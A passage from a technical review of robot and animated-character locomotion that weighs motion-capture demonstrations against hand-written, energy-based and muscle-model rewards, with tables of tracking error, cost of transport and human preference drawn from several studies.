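Zhang and colleagues measured the difference by training a simulated humanoid to imitate single clips. On a walking clip, the average position error was 13.2 cm for AMP and 0.9 cm for DeepMimic. The AMP walk could still have looked good, because the error includes the body's position in the room, which AMP's features leave out. A character that walks normally but slightly behind the recording therefore gets a large error. The researchers included AMP because their own method builds on it, and they say it wasn't designed for exact copying.

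This freedom helps when a character has to walk up to a target at any distance and punch it, because the character must depart from the recorded motion at some point. With AMP, such a character learned when to switch from walking to punching without a planner. An animator who needs a character to hit certain poses at certain times would prefer tracking.

### Hand-set weights in the tracking reward

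Tracking arguably replaces one set of hand-tuned numbers with another. The original DeepMimic reward has four weights and four scales. The version that Zhang and colleagues used as a baseline has five of each, plus a separate weight for each of 14 joints. That makes 24 numbers, compared with thirteen weights in a hand-written style reward, which tracking is supposed to save engineers from tuning.

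Zhang and colleagues tried six settings of these numbers on a large collection of motions, and three similar ones worked well. Of the others, one learned slowly, one did badly on every measure, and one kept the body in the right place but jittered visibly. The jittery setting had a scale of 1 for joint speed, compared with 0.01 in the setting they finally chose. At a scale of 1, the reward for a joint whose speed is wrong by 3 radians per second is $e^{-9}$, or about 0.0001, and shaking a little less barely raises it. This is probably part of why the policy didn't learn to stop shaking. They also had to retune when they moved from the humanoid to a Sony robot, changing six of the ten weights and scales.

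In a hand-written reward, however, speed and low effort conflict, so every change to $\lambda$ changes which trip is best. The terms of a tracking reward all reach their maximum together, when the motion matches the recording. If the mass on the rail has to track the gentle trip, that trip earns the top score with any positive weights, whereas the usable values of $\lambda$ in the hand-written reward spanned a factor of only 2.25. The weights in a tracking reward affect how easily training finds the recorded motion, but they change which motion is best only if the robot can't reproduce the recording exactly, which is common on real hardware.

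The *adversarial differential discriminator* (ADD), which Zhang and colleagues introduced, removes most of these numbers while still following the clip. At each moment, the program lists the differences between the character and the recording, such as errors in joint angle, speed and position. A classifier then learns to tell this list, $\Delta$, from a list of zeros, which is what a perfect copy would produce:

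$$\max_D \;\log D(0) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log(1-D(\Delta))\big] - \lambda_{GP}\,\mathcal{L}_{GP}$$

The policy's reward is $-\log(1-D(\Delta))$. The classifier's only positive example is the list of zeros, so it could learn to accept exactly zero and reject everything else. The reward would then not indicate whether the policy was getting closer. The last term, a penalty on steep changes in the classifier's output, prevents this. As the character masters the easier parts of the motion, the classifier gives more weight to the remaining errors.

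The results show average errors over five training runs:

| Motion | Position error, DeepMimic | Position error, ADD | Joint-speed error, DeepMimic | Joint-speed error, ADD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.9 cm | 0.9 cm | 0.29 rad/s | 0.21 rad/s |
| Run | 1.3 cm | 16.5 cm | 0.58 rad/s | 0.48 rad/s |
| Roll | 11.5 cm | 15.2 cm | 0.99 rad/s | 1.33 rad/s |
| Cartwheel | 14.4 cm | 1.7 cm | 0.66 rad/s | 0.32 rad/s |
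| Vault over boxes | 22.3 cm | 3.0 cm | 0.78 rad/s | 0.47 rad/s |
| 47 minutes of dance | 4.5 cm | 4.4 cm | 0.50 rad/s | 0.39 rad/s |

ADD mostly did as well or better, and its dancing was smoother. DeepMimic tripped over the boxes and then ran in place. But for this comparison, Zhang and colleagues switched off a rule from recent tracking systems that ends a run when the character strays too far from the recorded pose. They did this because AMP can't use the rule, which might have prevented some of the failures.

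Without that rule, ADD also failed on some motions. The character lay down and got up again instead of rolling, and stood still instead of doing a sideways flip. It also ran well but in the wrong place, probably because the body's position takes up only three entries in a long list of errors. ADD still needs some tuning too, since the penalty on the classifier had to be ten times weaker for a climbing motion than for the others.

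An experiment by Zhang and colleagues slightly weakens the case for demonstrations. They used ADD to train a simulated four-legged robot without a recording, replacing the recorded pose with targets for twelve quantities, such as a body height of 0.3 metres and a limit on torque. They compared the result with a tuned version of Rudin and colleagues' hand-written reward. The ADD robot lifted its feet higher and took longer strides, while the robot trained on the hand-written reward jittered and shuffled. The ADD robot followed the commanded speed slightly less well. Part of the apparent benefit of a recording may therefore come from a better way of combining the terms, although engineers still had to choose the quantities and their targets.

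### How much tuning is left

*ZEST* gives a good picture of recent practice, because Sleiman and colleagues set out to make tracking work on real robots with as little tuning as possible. They used motion capture, phone videos and hand-made animations as references for three robots: Atlas, a smaller humanoid called the Unitree G1, and Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot. Their reward still has twelve terms:

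| Part of the reward | Terms | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Position, orientation, speed and rate of turn of the body; joint angles; positions and orientations of key body parts | 1 for each of the seven |
| Penalties | Abrupt changes in action | 0.15 |
| | Joint acceleration | 0.00001 |
| | Passing joint limits | 1 |
| | Passing torque limits | 0.1 |
| Survival | A constant for every step before the run ends | 1 |

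These twelve terms are nearly as many as the thirteen style terms in the hand-written reward for the quadruped, but the recording replaces the terms that described a good walk, such as those for bobbing, tilting and time in the air. All four penalties have counterparts in the hand-written list, and they mainly keep commands smooth and within what the hardware can do. This also makes the reward much easier to reuse. The same twelve terms served for walking, breakdancing, cartwheels and a backflip by Spot, and each robot needed only one group of settings for all its movements. A hand-written penalty on touching the ground with anything but the feet is sensible for walking but would rule out crawling.

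The tracking terms are also deliberately loose. The body-position term falls by half only when the error reaches about 67 cm, compared with 26 cm for the centre-of-mass term in DeepMimic. References from video contain jitter and feet that slide along the floor, and a policy that followed them exactly would copy those faults. Sleiman and colleagues think the loose fit allowed Atlas to dance from phone videos without much data cleaning. On Spot, some animations included motions that the robot could not physically perform, and the policy briefly departed from them to stay upright.

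Much of the remaining effort went into the training setup rather than the reward. For difficult moves, the simulator at first applied an extra force to support the robot's body, as a gymnastics coach supports a student, and withdrew it as the tracking improved. Without this help, training took about twice as long to reach the same success rate. The program also started more runs from the parts of a clip where the robot kept failing.

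An accurate model of the motors mattered even more. The G1's waist and ankles have linkages that change how much the motors' inertia resists each joint's movement. Sleiman and colleagues trained policies for three movements with and without these linkages in the model, and set the joint stiffness from the same model in each case. The two versions did about equally well in simulation, but on the real robot the policies trained with the linkages worked and the others consistently failed, even though the recordings and reward were the same.

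Sleiman and colleagues trained a separate policy for each movement the real robots performed, taking about ten hours per policy on one graphics processor. They also trained a single policy on 15 movements in simulation, but have not yet tested whether it can follow a movement it was not trained on.

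## What do direct comparisons show?

Escontrela and colleagues ran the clearest early test when they trained their four-legged robot with the task reward alone, with the thirteen hand-written style terms added, and with AMP and the dog recordings instead. In simulation, they measured how fast each policy moved and its mechanical cost of transport:

| | 0.4 m/s commanded | 0.8 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 1.6 m/s |
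|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average speed (m/s)** | | | | |
| Task reward only | 0.42 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 1.61 |
| Hand-written style terms | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 1.67 |
| AMP | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 1.52 |
| **Cost of transport** | | | | |
| Task reward only | 14.03 | 8.00 | 6.05 | 5.18 |
| Hand-written style terms | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| AMP | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.12 |

With AMP, the robot used 21 to 32% less energy per metre than with the hand-written terms. (The paper's text gives 1.65 as the highest cost for the hand-written terms, but its table has nothing above 1.54.)

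The task-only policy wasted so much energy because it moved by vibrating its feet. Multiplying its cost of transport by its speed gives the power it used per newton of the robot's weight. That power rose only from 5.9 to 8.3 watts per newton as speed nearly quadrupled, so most of it probably went into the shaking at every speed. With AMP, power rose roughly in line with speed, from 0.4 to 1.7 watts per newton.

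The hand-written terms removed most of this waste without any recordings. At 0.8 metres per second, they cut the cost of transport from 8.00 to 1.37, and AMP cut it to 0.93. At all four speeds, the hand-written terms achieved more than 90% of AMP's reduction. An engineer who only needs to stop a robot from shaking violently may not need recordings of a dog.

AMP also did worse at the task itself. The task-only policy followed the commanded speed most closely at the three higher speeds, and the policy trained with hand-written terms came closest at 0.4 metres per second. The AMP policy was too slow at every speed, by up to 0.09 metres per second. This is unsurprising, because the task reward has a weight of 0.35 and falls exponentially with the speed error. Even if the task reward depends only on speed, an error of 0.09 lowers the total by only about 0.03 points, which a slightly more dog-like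 walk can easily make up for.

Walking more slowly doesn't explain the energy saving, though. The policy trained with hand-written reward terms used about the same energy per metre between 0.88 and 1.67 metres per second, and the AMP policy used less at 1.52 metres per second than that policy did at any speed tested.

### Did the dog save the energy?

Escontrela and colleagues argue that evolution has made dogs efficient, and that the policy learned some of that efficiency from the recordings, including when to change gait. When the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 metres per second, the real robot switched from a pace to a canter, which includes a moment with all four feet off the ground. The recordings contained both gaits, and no term in the reward specified when to use each one.

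This is plausible, but the hand-written reward also did little to discourage energy use. Its torque penalty had a weight of 0.00001. By the paper's formula, twelve motors each producing 30 newton-metres would reduce the robot's reward by about 0.001 points per step, while following the commands could add 1.5. The other penalties discouraged some waste indirectly, but nobody had tuned this reward for efficiency. A hand-written reward designed to minimise energy would have been a much harder test.

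The energy figures also come from simulation and count only mechanical work, so they don't show how much battery power the real robot would save.

Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, provide a useful follow-up. Their hand-written reward for a Unitree G1 humanoid already included terms for effort, smoothness and posture. Instead of replacing these terms, they trained some policies with the same reward and others with AMP added, using recordings of people walking forwards. The table gives averages over three training runs of each kind, for forward commands in simulation:

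| | Hand-written reward | Hand-written reward plus AMP |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of transport at matched speeds | 0.564 | 0.498 |
| Average speed error | 0.11 m/s | 0.26 m/s |
| Runs in which the robot failed to make progress | 0.02% | 16% |

These energy figures include the work that motors do when they brake a joint. Escontrela and colleagues left that work out, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

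The policies with AMP walked more slowly, averaging about 0.9 to 1 metre per second against 1.23 for the others, so Choi and colleagues grouped the runs by actual speed before comparing them. The energy saving was then 11.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points between training runs. Without the matching, it was 8%, with a standard deviation of 9.1 points.

So recordings can still save energy when the hand-written reward penalises effort, but in this case the saving was smaller and the robot became much less reliable. It failed to get going in one run out of six, which is too often for it to be much use. The energy figures may also slightly overstate AMP's efficiency, because the calculation leaves out runs in which the robot travelled less than half a metre. Choi and colleagues got the best results by adding more hand-designed guidance to the recordings. They tilted gravity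 and added temporary reward terms early in training, which reduced the failures to 4.6% and made the robot more efficient.

They also tested one policy of each kind on a real G1. The policy with AMP had a cost of transport 10% lower walking forwards, 19% lower backwards and 17% lower sideways. The sideways result is odd, since AMP made sideways walking inefficient and unreliable in simulation. The hardware results are encouraging, but two to six walks in each direction are too few to establish how large the saving is.

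In simulation, the robot learned from the recordings to move more like a person, and gained some of a person's efficiency with that movement. With AMP, its ankles began to push off at the end of each step, as a person's do. Their share of the positive work done by the hips, knees and ankles doubled, from 5.4% to 10.8%, but in people it is 40 to 50%. The knees' share fell from 31% to 17%, close to the human figure. The AMP classifier compares movements and has no data on how much work the motors do, so there is no particular reason for it to reproduce the way people divide work among their joints. The robot also lacks the elastic tendons that supply part of a person's ankle power.

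### Similar performance, different gait

The robots in these experiments gave up some accuracy for style. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *HuMBLE*, tried to avoid that trade-off on Boston Dynamics' Atlas. They recorded about three hours of people walking, running, turning and sidestepping, and trained in three steps:

1. A first policy learned to track the recordings.
2. A second policy learned to copy the first one, but received only a commanded speed and direction, without the recorded poses.
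3. The second policy trained further, with half of the simulated robots following arbitrary commands and the other half still tracking recordings.

The comparison policy was trained from scratch to follow commands and resist pushes. It had the same inputs, outputs and random variations in the simulator, but no human motion data.

In simulation, the two policies followed most commands about equally well and coped with similar pushes. The policy trained on recordings could withstand a push of up to 1,400 newtons for a fifth of a second in some directions. It was also more accurate at very low speeds, probably because the recordings included slow shuffling steps that are hard to discover by trial and error. The policy trained from scratch usually reached high speeds sooner, which the researchers attribute to how gradually people speed up.

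This is good evidence that human recordings don't have to make a robot clumsy or fragile. The evidence that they made its movement more natural is weaker. In the researchers' descriptions of video and photographs, the robot straightened its knees, rolled from heel to toe, coordinated its arms and legs better and stepped more quietly than the one trained from scratch. The team also measured how closely their policy matched human motion on a simulated G1. Its joint angles differed from the recordings by about 3 degrees on average, but the main results don't include a comparable figure for the policy trained from scratch.

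Choi and colleagues noticed that their robot walked with its knees more bent without AMP. This agrees with *Natural Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Generative Motion Prior* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which lists bent-leg gaits among the usual faults of humanoid controllers that ignore human motion. Choi and colleagues counted only mechanical work, which leaves out the energy that motors use to hold up a bent leg, so straighter legs could save more energy than their figures suggest.

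A second experiment in *HuMBLE* isolates the effect of the recordings better. The team took one policy that had already learned to walk like a person and continued its training with five different mixtures of tracking recordings and following commands. More time on tracking generally kept the policy closer to human motion, while more time on commands made it follow them more accurately. The policy soon developed a wiggling torso and strange arm swings when the recordings were dropped altogether. When trained only on recordings, it fell over if told to sidestep quickly, because they contained few examples of this.

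In the first of these failures, the policy started with a natural gait but drifted away from it. If plain reinforcement learning produced odd movement only because training from scratch tends to get stuck on a strange gait, starting with a natural one should have solved the problem. The reward for following commands therefore either favoured the odd movements or did too little to discourage them.

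### What do people prefer?

Distance from human recordings is a convenient measure of naturalness, but it favours any policy trained to reduce that distance. *Biomechanical Comparisons Reveal Divergence of Human and Humanoid Gaits* (2026) notes that robotics lacks quantitative standards for judging gait. One alternative is to have people judge videos without knowing which method produced each one.

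Kalaria, Harithas and colleagues (2025), in *DreamControl*, did this with a simulated G1 that had to handle objects, kick, punch, jump and sit. They used a model trained on human motion data to generate a movement for each task, rather than recording a demonstration. The model worked from a text instruction and a target, such as a point the wrist should reach at a certain time. They converted the movement to the robot's proportions and rewarded the policy for following it and for completing the task. The rival policy had a hand-written task reward that included hints to guide it towards success.

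They showed 40 people pairs of videos in random order and asked which looked more human. They also measured *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes, which is lower for smoother motion:

| Task | Success, hand-written reward | Success, generated motion | Jerk, hand-written reward (m/s³) | Jerk, generated motion (m/s³) | Preference for generated motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 15.1% | 95.4% | 211 | 148 | 85% |
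| Press a button | 99.8% | 99.3% | 236 | 162 | 83% |
| Punch a target | 100% | 99.7% | 230 | 200 | 93% |
| Kick a target | 97.6% | 98.6% | 361 | 253 | 83% |
| Jump | 0% | 100% | 236 | 149 | 95% |

The button, punch and kick rows are the most informative. People strongly preferred the policy that followed human-like motion even though both policies nearly always succeeded, so they weren't simply choosing the robot that did the job. The jump is a less fair comparison because, under the other policy, the robot only stretched its knees and never jumped. Most people were probably comparing a jump with a failure to jump.

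The policies differed in more than the motion they followed. The reward for following the generated motion also penalised high torque, joint acceleration and abrupt changes in commands. Kalaria and colleagues describe the rival reward as containing only task terms, so it seems to have had no such penalties. The penalties may account for much of the difference in jerk and some of the difference in preference. Escontrela and colleagues showed how much penalties could achieve without recordings by training a policy with hand-written style terms, but *DreamControl* has no equivalent.

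Penalties are a less likely explanation for the difference in success. The robot picked objects off the ground in every trial with two types of grasp, while the rival policy never did. It also opened every drawer and every door, while the rival opened 24.5% of drawers and 15.4% of doors. A policy that only followed the generated motion, with no task reward, succeeded at least 96% of the time on ten of the eleven tasks. A robot must bend its knees before it can jump, and crouch without falling before it can reach an object on the floor. Random attempts rarely combine these steps, but the generated motion already includes them. The simulator also placed each object where the generated hand would reach it, which made the motion especially useful.

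Kalaria and colleagues then ran several of their policies on a real G1. They did not report the same tests for the rival policy, so we can't tell how much the generated motion improved success on hardware. For most tasks with objects, they kept the robot's legs still because its camera system was too slow to track the object while the robot moved.

### Recordings without a style reward

In the comparisons so far, human or animal motion helped to determine the reward. *MIMIC-MJX* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested another way to use it, on a simulated rat. The researchers first trained a neural network to reproduce the recorded movements of real rats. The first half of the network compressed the next few recorded poses into a short list of numbers, and the second half combined those numbers with the simulated rat's sensory input to produce motor commands. They then froze the second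 half and trained a new policy to supply the numbers. The new policy could choose what the rat did, but the frozen half, which had learned to move like a real rat, still produced the motor commands.

They compared it with a policy that controlled the motors directly and learned from scratch. Both had the same deliberately simple task rewards, with no terms for style. In the first task, the rat had to hold a target speed. The policy from scratch learned a jittery, unnatural gait, while the one with the rat-like controller produced a pattern of footfalls very similar to that of real rats. But the policy from scratch could reach 2 metres per second, and the other never got above about 0.6, which is roughly two standard deviations above the average speed in the recordings.

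The second task was to climb out of a bowl with uneven ground. The policy with the rat-like controller succeeded, while the policy trained from scratch failed completely. The researchers then replaced the rat's motors with ones that accept a target position instead of a torque, and the policy trained from scratch escaped too, although it still moved unnaturally. Its original failure was therefore partly due to how it controlled the body, which an engineer could fix without recordings. The unnatural movement persisted because the reward still didn't penalise it.

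Both policies had the same task reward, so this experiment separates the effect of the recordings from that of the task reward unusually well. But it doesn't compare recordings with a good hand-written style reward. The rat-like controller also had some hand-written help, because the reward used to train it on the recordings penalized energy use.

The researchers could also adjust how closely the controller kept the rat to the recorded movements. While the controller was learning to imitate, they added random noise to the information it received about the rat's body, so that it relied more on the numbers that specified what to do next. More noise let later policies reach higher speeds, but made their gaits less natural.

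## Can reinforcement learning produce natural motion without demonstrations?

The hand-written reward that led to higher energy use than the dog recordings barely penalised effort, so it was a weak baseline. Biologists think horses change from walking to trotting to save energy, since each gait is the most efficient over a certain range of speeds, and horses do this without motion capture. A critic of demonstrations could therefore argue that trained robots shake and flail because engineers leave effort out of the reward and simulate bodies with ideal motors and no muscles or tendons. Engineers could correct both faults without recording any demonstrations.

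### Three gaits from one energy penalty

Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, tested the first half of this argument on the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kg. Their reward was

$$r = 20v^* - 20\,|v_x - v^*| - v_y^2 - \omega^2 - 0.04\,\tau^{\top}\dot{q}$$

Here $v^*$ is the commanded speed, $v_x$ and $v_y$ are the forward and sideways speeds, and $\omega$ is the rate of turn. The first term is a survival bonus, and the last penalises mechanical power.

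A robot that stands still receives the bonus of $20v^*$ but loses the same amount for its speed error, so it scores zero. A robot that moves at the commanded speed scores $20v^*$ minus 0.04 times its power, so moving is better as long as it takes less than $20/0.04 = 500$ joules per metre, whatever the commanded speed. The gaits that emerged used about 31 to 91, assuming the reported figures are in joules, which left far more room for the penalty than in the example of the mass on the rail. The penalty was still large enough to matter, since at the highest speed it reduced the reward by about 5 points per step out of a possible 30.

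Fu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of three speeds:

| Commanded speed | Gait that emerged | Speed of the real robot | Energy per metre, learned policy | Energy per metre, conventional controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 m/s | Walk, one foot after another | 0.396 m/s | 30.7 | 87.0 |
| 0.9 m/s | Trot, with diagonal pairs of feet | 0.914 m/s | 41.2 | 77.2 |
| 1.5 m/s | Bounce, with all four feet landing nearly together | 1.714 m/s | 90.7 | 93.9 |

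The reward had no term for any of these gaits, and the real robot's feet touched the ground in the same order as in simulation. This is good evidence that an energy penalty can produce recognisable animal gaits.

The energy figures are less impressive. They come from simulation, and the conventional controller followed a preset pattern of footfalls without trying to save energy, yet it used only about 3% more energy than the learned policy at the highest speed. The penalty as written also lets negative work from braking cancel out positive work, whereas Escontrela and colleagues counted only positive work, so we can't use these figures to judge whether the A1 was more efficient than the robot that imitated a dog.

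To compare the robot with animals, the researchers used the *Froude number*, $v^2/(gh)$, which adjusts speed $v$ for leg length $h$. The robot's three values were 0.06, 0.32 and 1.11, close to the values at which sheep change gait (0.05, 0.30 and 1.10). The match shows that the robot moved like a sheep at comparable speeds. But the researchers chose the robot's speeds, so the match doesn't show that the robot would change gait at the same points.

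When Fu and colleagues removed the energy term, every policy tapped its feet on the ground at high frequency, like the vibrating robot at the start of this report. Even with the full reward, all ten training runs on perfectly flat ground produced tilted, unstable gaits. Good gaits appeared only when the simulated ground was slightly bumpy, which encouraged the robot to lift its feet. Each run also ended if the body rolled more than about 23 degrees, pitched more than about 11 degrees or sank below 28 cm. Some of the good posture therefore came from the environment rather than from saving energy.

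At first, a single policy for all speeds learned only to walk and trot. Fu and colleagues fixed this by recording their three finished policies, which they had trained without demonstrations, and training the new policy to copy the recordings. They gradually reduced the weight on copying as training went on.

### Help with balance

Two-legged bodies fall more easily, which makes a strong effort penalty harder to use. Yu, Turk and Liu (2018), in *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion*, found that with such a penalty, simulated characters typically learned to stand still or fall slowly. Walking would have earned more reward, but training failed to discover it, whereas on the rail a strong penalty made standing still the best policy.

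The solution was a *curriculum*, a series of tasks that starts easy and gets harder. A virtual spring at the character's pelvis kept it from falling sideways, and another force pushed it towards the commanded speed. The program weakened this help in stages. To reach the next stage, the character had to keep its balance for six seconds and earn at least 70% of the reward it had earned with full help. By the end it walked unaided, and the reward function had stayed the same throughout.

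Yu and colleagues also penalised lopsided control. Rewarding a symmetrical gait directly is awkward because the program has to wait for a whole stride before it can compare the two sides. They compared the policy's commands in mirrored situations instead:

$$L_{\text{sym}} = \sum_i \big\|\pi(s_i) - \Psi_a\big(\pi(\Psi_s(s_i))\big)\big\|^2$$

The function $\Psi_s$ swaps left and right in the character's state, and $\Psi_a$ does the same for its commands. If the policy bends the right knee in some pose, it should bend the left knee by the same amount in the mirror image of that pose. The legs can still alternate, because the penalty does not require both sides to do the same thing at once.

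A simplified biped walked at 1 metre per second and ran at 5. A full humanoid swung its arms when it ran, which steadied its torso, but barely moved them when it walked. A four-legged character trotted at 2 metres per second, and at 7 it either trotted or galloped depending on the random seed. Training with an effort penalty can therefore produce different gaits at the same speed. Without the symmetry penalty, learning took longer and the gaits were usually lopsided. *On Learning Symmetric Locomotion* (Abdolhosseini, Ling and colleagues, 2019) later compared four ways of encouraging symmetry, because symmetry might speed up learning and make movement more efficient and more attractive.

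### Bodies with muscles

In *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations*, Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues (2023) used simulated muscles instead of motors. Their reward had three parts: reaching 1.2 metres per second (close to the most economical human walking speed), minimising muscle effort, and avoiding pain.

The researchers needed the pain term because the model saved effort by bending its knees backwards against their limits, so that the joints carried its weight and the muscles could relax. They penalised force against a joint's limit, along with foot forces above 1.2 times body weight. When they trained the models to run, the legs crossed and hit each other and the models hopped, so even with a realistic body, the researchers had to add another penalty to the reward.

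As in *Hold My Beer*, the effort penalty grew as the model learned. The program raised the penalty's weight while the model walked well and lowered it when walking got worse. This lets an engineer set a standard for walking and cut effort as far as that standard allows, instead of choosing a fixed weight and then finding out how well the model walks.

The researchers measured the match with human walking as the share of a stride in which the model's average movement stayed within one standard deviation of human data:

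| Model | Muscles | Match with human walking | Distance on uneven ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs moving in a vertical plane | 18 | 67% | 10.4 m |
| Simple three-dimensional body | 22 | 73% | 5.6 m |
| Detailed body with a flexible trunk | 90 | 50% | 10.6 m |
| Detailed body with movable toes | 80 | 43% | Not tested |

The measure is strict because a small constant shift in a joint angle can lower the score a lot. On the simplest model, a controller built from hand-designed reflexes matched human walking about as well as the learned policies did (68%), but it covered only 2.5 metres of uneven ground. The learned policies' balance is impressive because they had trained only on flat ground.

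Schumacher and colleagues still used human recordings to tune the reward weights, and for each model they reported the most human-like policy from ten training runs. The table therefore shows the method's best results, and a team without human data could not have selected them in the same way. The researchers also tried rewards based on metabolic energy and cost of transport, but these made the movement less like the human data. They suspect that minimising energy is not enough for a learner as flexible as reinforcement learning.

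*FreeMusco* (Kim and Lee, 2025) used no motion data to train three bodies with 120 muscles each: a human, an ostrich and an invented "Chimanoid", which is the human with arms 20% longer and legs 30% shorter. The objective covered speed, direction, balance, energy and closeness to a standing pose. For speed, posture and uprightness, it compared averages over about a second, so the body could sway and change speed within a stride. When Kim and Lee penalised speed errors at every step instead, the human model reached only 0.48 metres per second against a target of 1.2. With averaging, it reached 1.16.

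The Chimanoid is the best argument for this approach. Its target pose was upright, yet it learned to trot on all fours. In another test, it started on two legs and dropped to four as the researchers lowered its energy target. The Chimanoid is an imaginary animal, so there are no recordings of it to learn from, and a recording of a person would have favoured the wrong gait.

Kim and Lee then trained a motor-driven humanoid on the same objective. It couldn't keep its balance. After they tuned its torque limits by hand, it took very short, rapid steps. They conclude that the muscle model keeps movement within a plausible range. A muscle can only pull, and it produces less force the faster it shortens, which makes rapid shaking harder.

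But this comparison used an objective that Kim and Lee had designed for muscles. Yu and colleagues' humanoid was driven by joint torques and did learn to walk, with the help of a curriculum and a symmetry penalty. Muscles are therefore one way to make up for a weak objective. They are more useful in animation than in robotics, because adding muscles to the simulation of a motor-driven robot makes the simulation less accurate.

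### Simple walking machines as guides

The gait can also come from a much simpler machine. Liu and Lau (2025), in *Reduced-Order Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Demonstration-Free Humanoid Locomotion*, simulated a weight on two springy legs and trained it to move forwards. They recorded the height of its body and the positions of its feet. A classifier like AMP's then rewarded a full humanoid for producing similar values. Both the simple machine and the humanoid could move only in a vertical plane.

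At 4 metres per second, the humanoid's average squared error relative to the simple machine was 44.4% lower than for a humanoid trained on speed alone. The improvement ranged from 71% for the height of the pelvis to 2.4% for the height of the left foot. This shows that the classifier had an effect, but it is weak evidence of natural movement, because the errors were measured against the same template that the humanoid had trained to match. If the errors are in metres, the left foot was still typically 44 cm from its horizontal position in the template, compared with 27 cm for the right. Liu and Lau describe the template gaits as energy-efficient, although the simple machine's reward covered only speed. They also didn't include a policy trained with AMP on human recordings, so we can't tell which kind of template works better.

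Choi and colleagues did make that comparison, because they also tested their tilted gravity and temporary reward terms without AMP. They took the idea from *passive walkers*, unpowered machines that walk down gentle slopes. The tilt was at most 5 degrees, and the temporary terms penalised positive motor work and rewarded moving at roughly the right speed. All of this had faded out before the last 44% of training. The table sets this slope guidance beside AMP for walking forwards in simulation, at matched speeds:

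| Added to the hand-written reward | Reduction in cost of transport | Runs in which the robot failed to make progress |
|---|---|---|
| Slope guidance | 3.75% | 0.07% |
| AMP | 11.67% | 16% |
| Both | 18.66% | 4.6% |

AMP saved about three times as much energy as the guidance, but the guidance did almost no harm to reliability. In a separate experiment limited to walking forwards, the guidance saved more energy, from 6.8% at 0.5 metres per second to 15.2% at 2 metres per second. Only part of this saving came from the slope. At 1 metre per second, the temporary reward terms saved 5.9% without the slope and 9.7% with it.

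The terms also depended on each other. Some policies moved forwards on one leg when trained with the tilt and the work penalty but no reward for moving at the right speed. In another test, the researchers left the tilt on throughout training, and the cost of transport on level ground at 2 metres per second doubled.

On the real robot, the slope guidance alone saved 4.5% of the energy used in walking forwards, which is within the variation between trials. It also left the knees bent, whereas AMP straightened them with or without the guidance. Saving energy and looking human are therefore separate results, at least for this robot and this measure of energy. The hand-written reward had no term for torque, and it would be useful to test whether adding one might straighten the knees without any recordings.

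### Smoothness penalties and hard limits

Engineers can also restrict how the policy behaves without describing a gait. The symmetry penalty acts on the policy itself rather than on the reward, and a smoothness penalty can do the same:

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = \|\pi(s_t) - \pi(s_{t+1})\|^2 + \|\pi(s_t) - \pi(s_t + \epsilon)\|^2$$

The first part keeps successive commands similar. The second limits how much the commands change when a small disturbance $\epsilon$, such as sensor noise, alters the observation. The training program can directly calculate how to adjust the policy to reduce these differences, whereas it has to estimate the effect of a reward term by trial and error.

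Smoothness methods help with jittery commands, but a robot can still flail its arms in smooth movements, and a policy that changes its commands too slowly may not recover from a stumble. Choi and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that these methods can also need retuning for each robot.

The other option is a hard limit. The engineer sets a maximum $c$ for the effort $C$, and the program adjusts the penalty's weight $\lambda$ to meet it:

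$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(C(\pi) - c\big)$$

$\lambda$ rises when the policy exceeds the effort limit and falls when it stays below it. For the mass on the rail, suppose the engineer limits effort to 6.1 units. The fastest one-metre trip within that limit takes 1.25 seconds. The program should settle on a $\lambda$ of about 0.068 without the engineer having to search for it. A limit on heat or power is also easier to choose than a weight, because it can come from the motor's specifications.

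However, these methods usually limit average effort over many runs, which can still allow full-force motion in some of them. If the target is two metres away, a gentle trip within the limit takes 1.98 seconds and loses 1.98 points. If the mass instead stands still in 73% of runs and makes the trip at full force in the rest, it uses the same average effort but loses only 1.84 points on average. To rule this out, the limit has to apply to every run.

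### Is this a demonstration by another name?

All these methods rely on prior knowledge about movement. Liu and Lau's template is effectively a demonstration, since a classifier compares the humanoid's motion with recorded motion. A simulated machine produced the recording instead of a person, but someone had to design that machine to walk in a suitable way.

Kim and Lee's standing pose is a single-frame demonstration. Learning failed without it, but the human model also copied its fully straight elbows and walked with stiff arms until the researchers used poses with bent elbows. Schumacher and colleagues took less from their human data, mainly a few reward weights and a choice between finished policies. By comparison, DeepMimic's walking clip supplied about 1,300 numbers.

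Muscle models and curricula don't specify a movement. A muscle model describes a body that can walk, run or hop. Yu and colleagues' curriculum applied supporting forces that made some gaits easier to discover, then removed them before training ended. Both methods take expertise to build, and recording someone walking may be easier, but they leave room for gaits that nobody demonstrated, such as the Chimanoid's trot. Fu and colleagues point out that a gait copied from a recording may look realistic without being efficient for the robot that copies it.

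The evidence that penalising effort can replace recorded demonstrations is strongest for four-legged robots moving steadily at a given speed. Successful examples with two-legged bodies needed more help, and the most detailed muscle models still moved noticeably differently from people.

Effort is also a poor guide to style. A person can walk cheerfully or wearily at the same speed, and at most one of these walks takes the least energy. Kim and Lee produced some variety, including walking on tiptoe and running with bent knees, by changing the target pose and energy level. This works for styles that someone can describe with a pose and an amount of effort. A particular person's walk also depends on the timing of many small movements, which are much easier to record than to describe.

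## When do demonstrations fail or cost more than they save?

A recording of a person's walk holds many details that would be hard to put into a formula, but if the person never stumbled, it doesn't show how to recover from a stumble. This is a serious problem for behaviour cloning, which learns only from recorded situations.

### Small mistakes that build up

Suppose a cloned policy picks a wrong action once in a thousand steps, on average, in situations the demonstrator also encountered. A mistake may take it into a situation the demonstrator never encountered. It has no examples to copy there, so it is more likely to make another mistake and drift further from the demonstrations.

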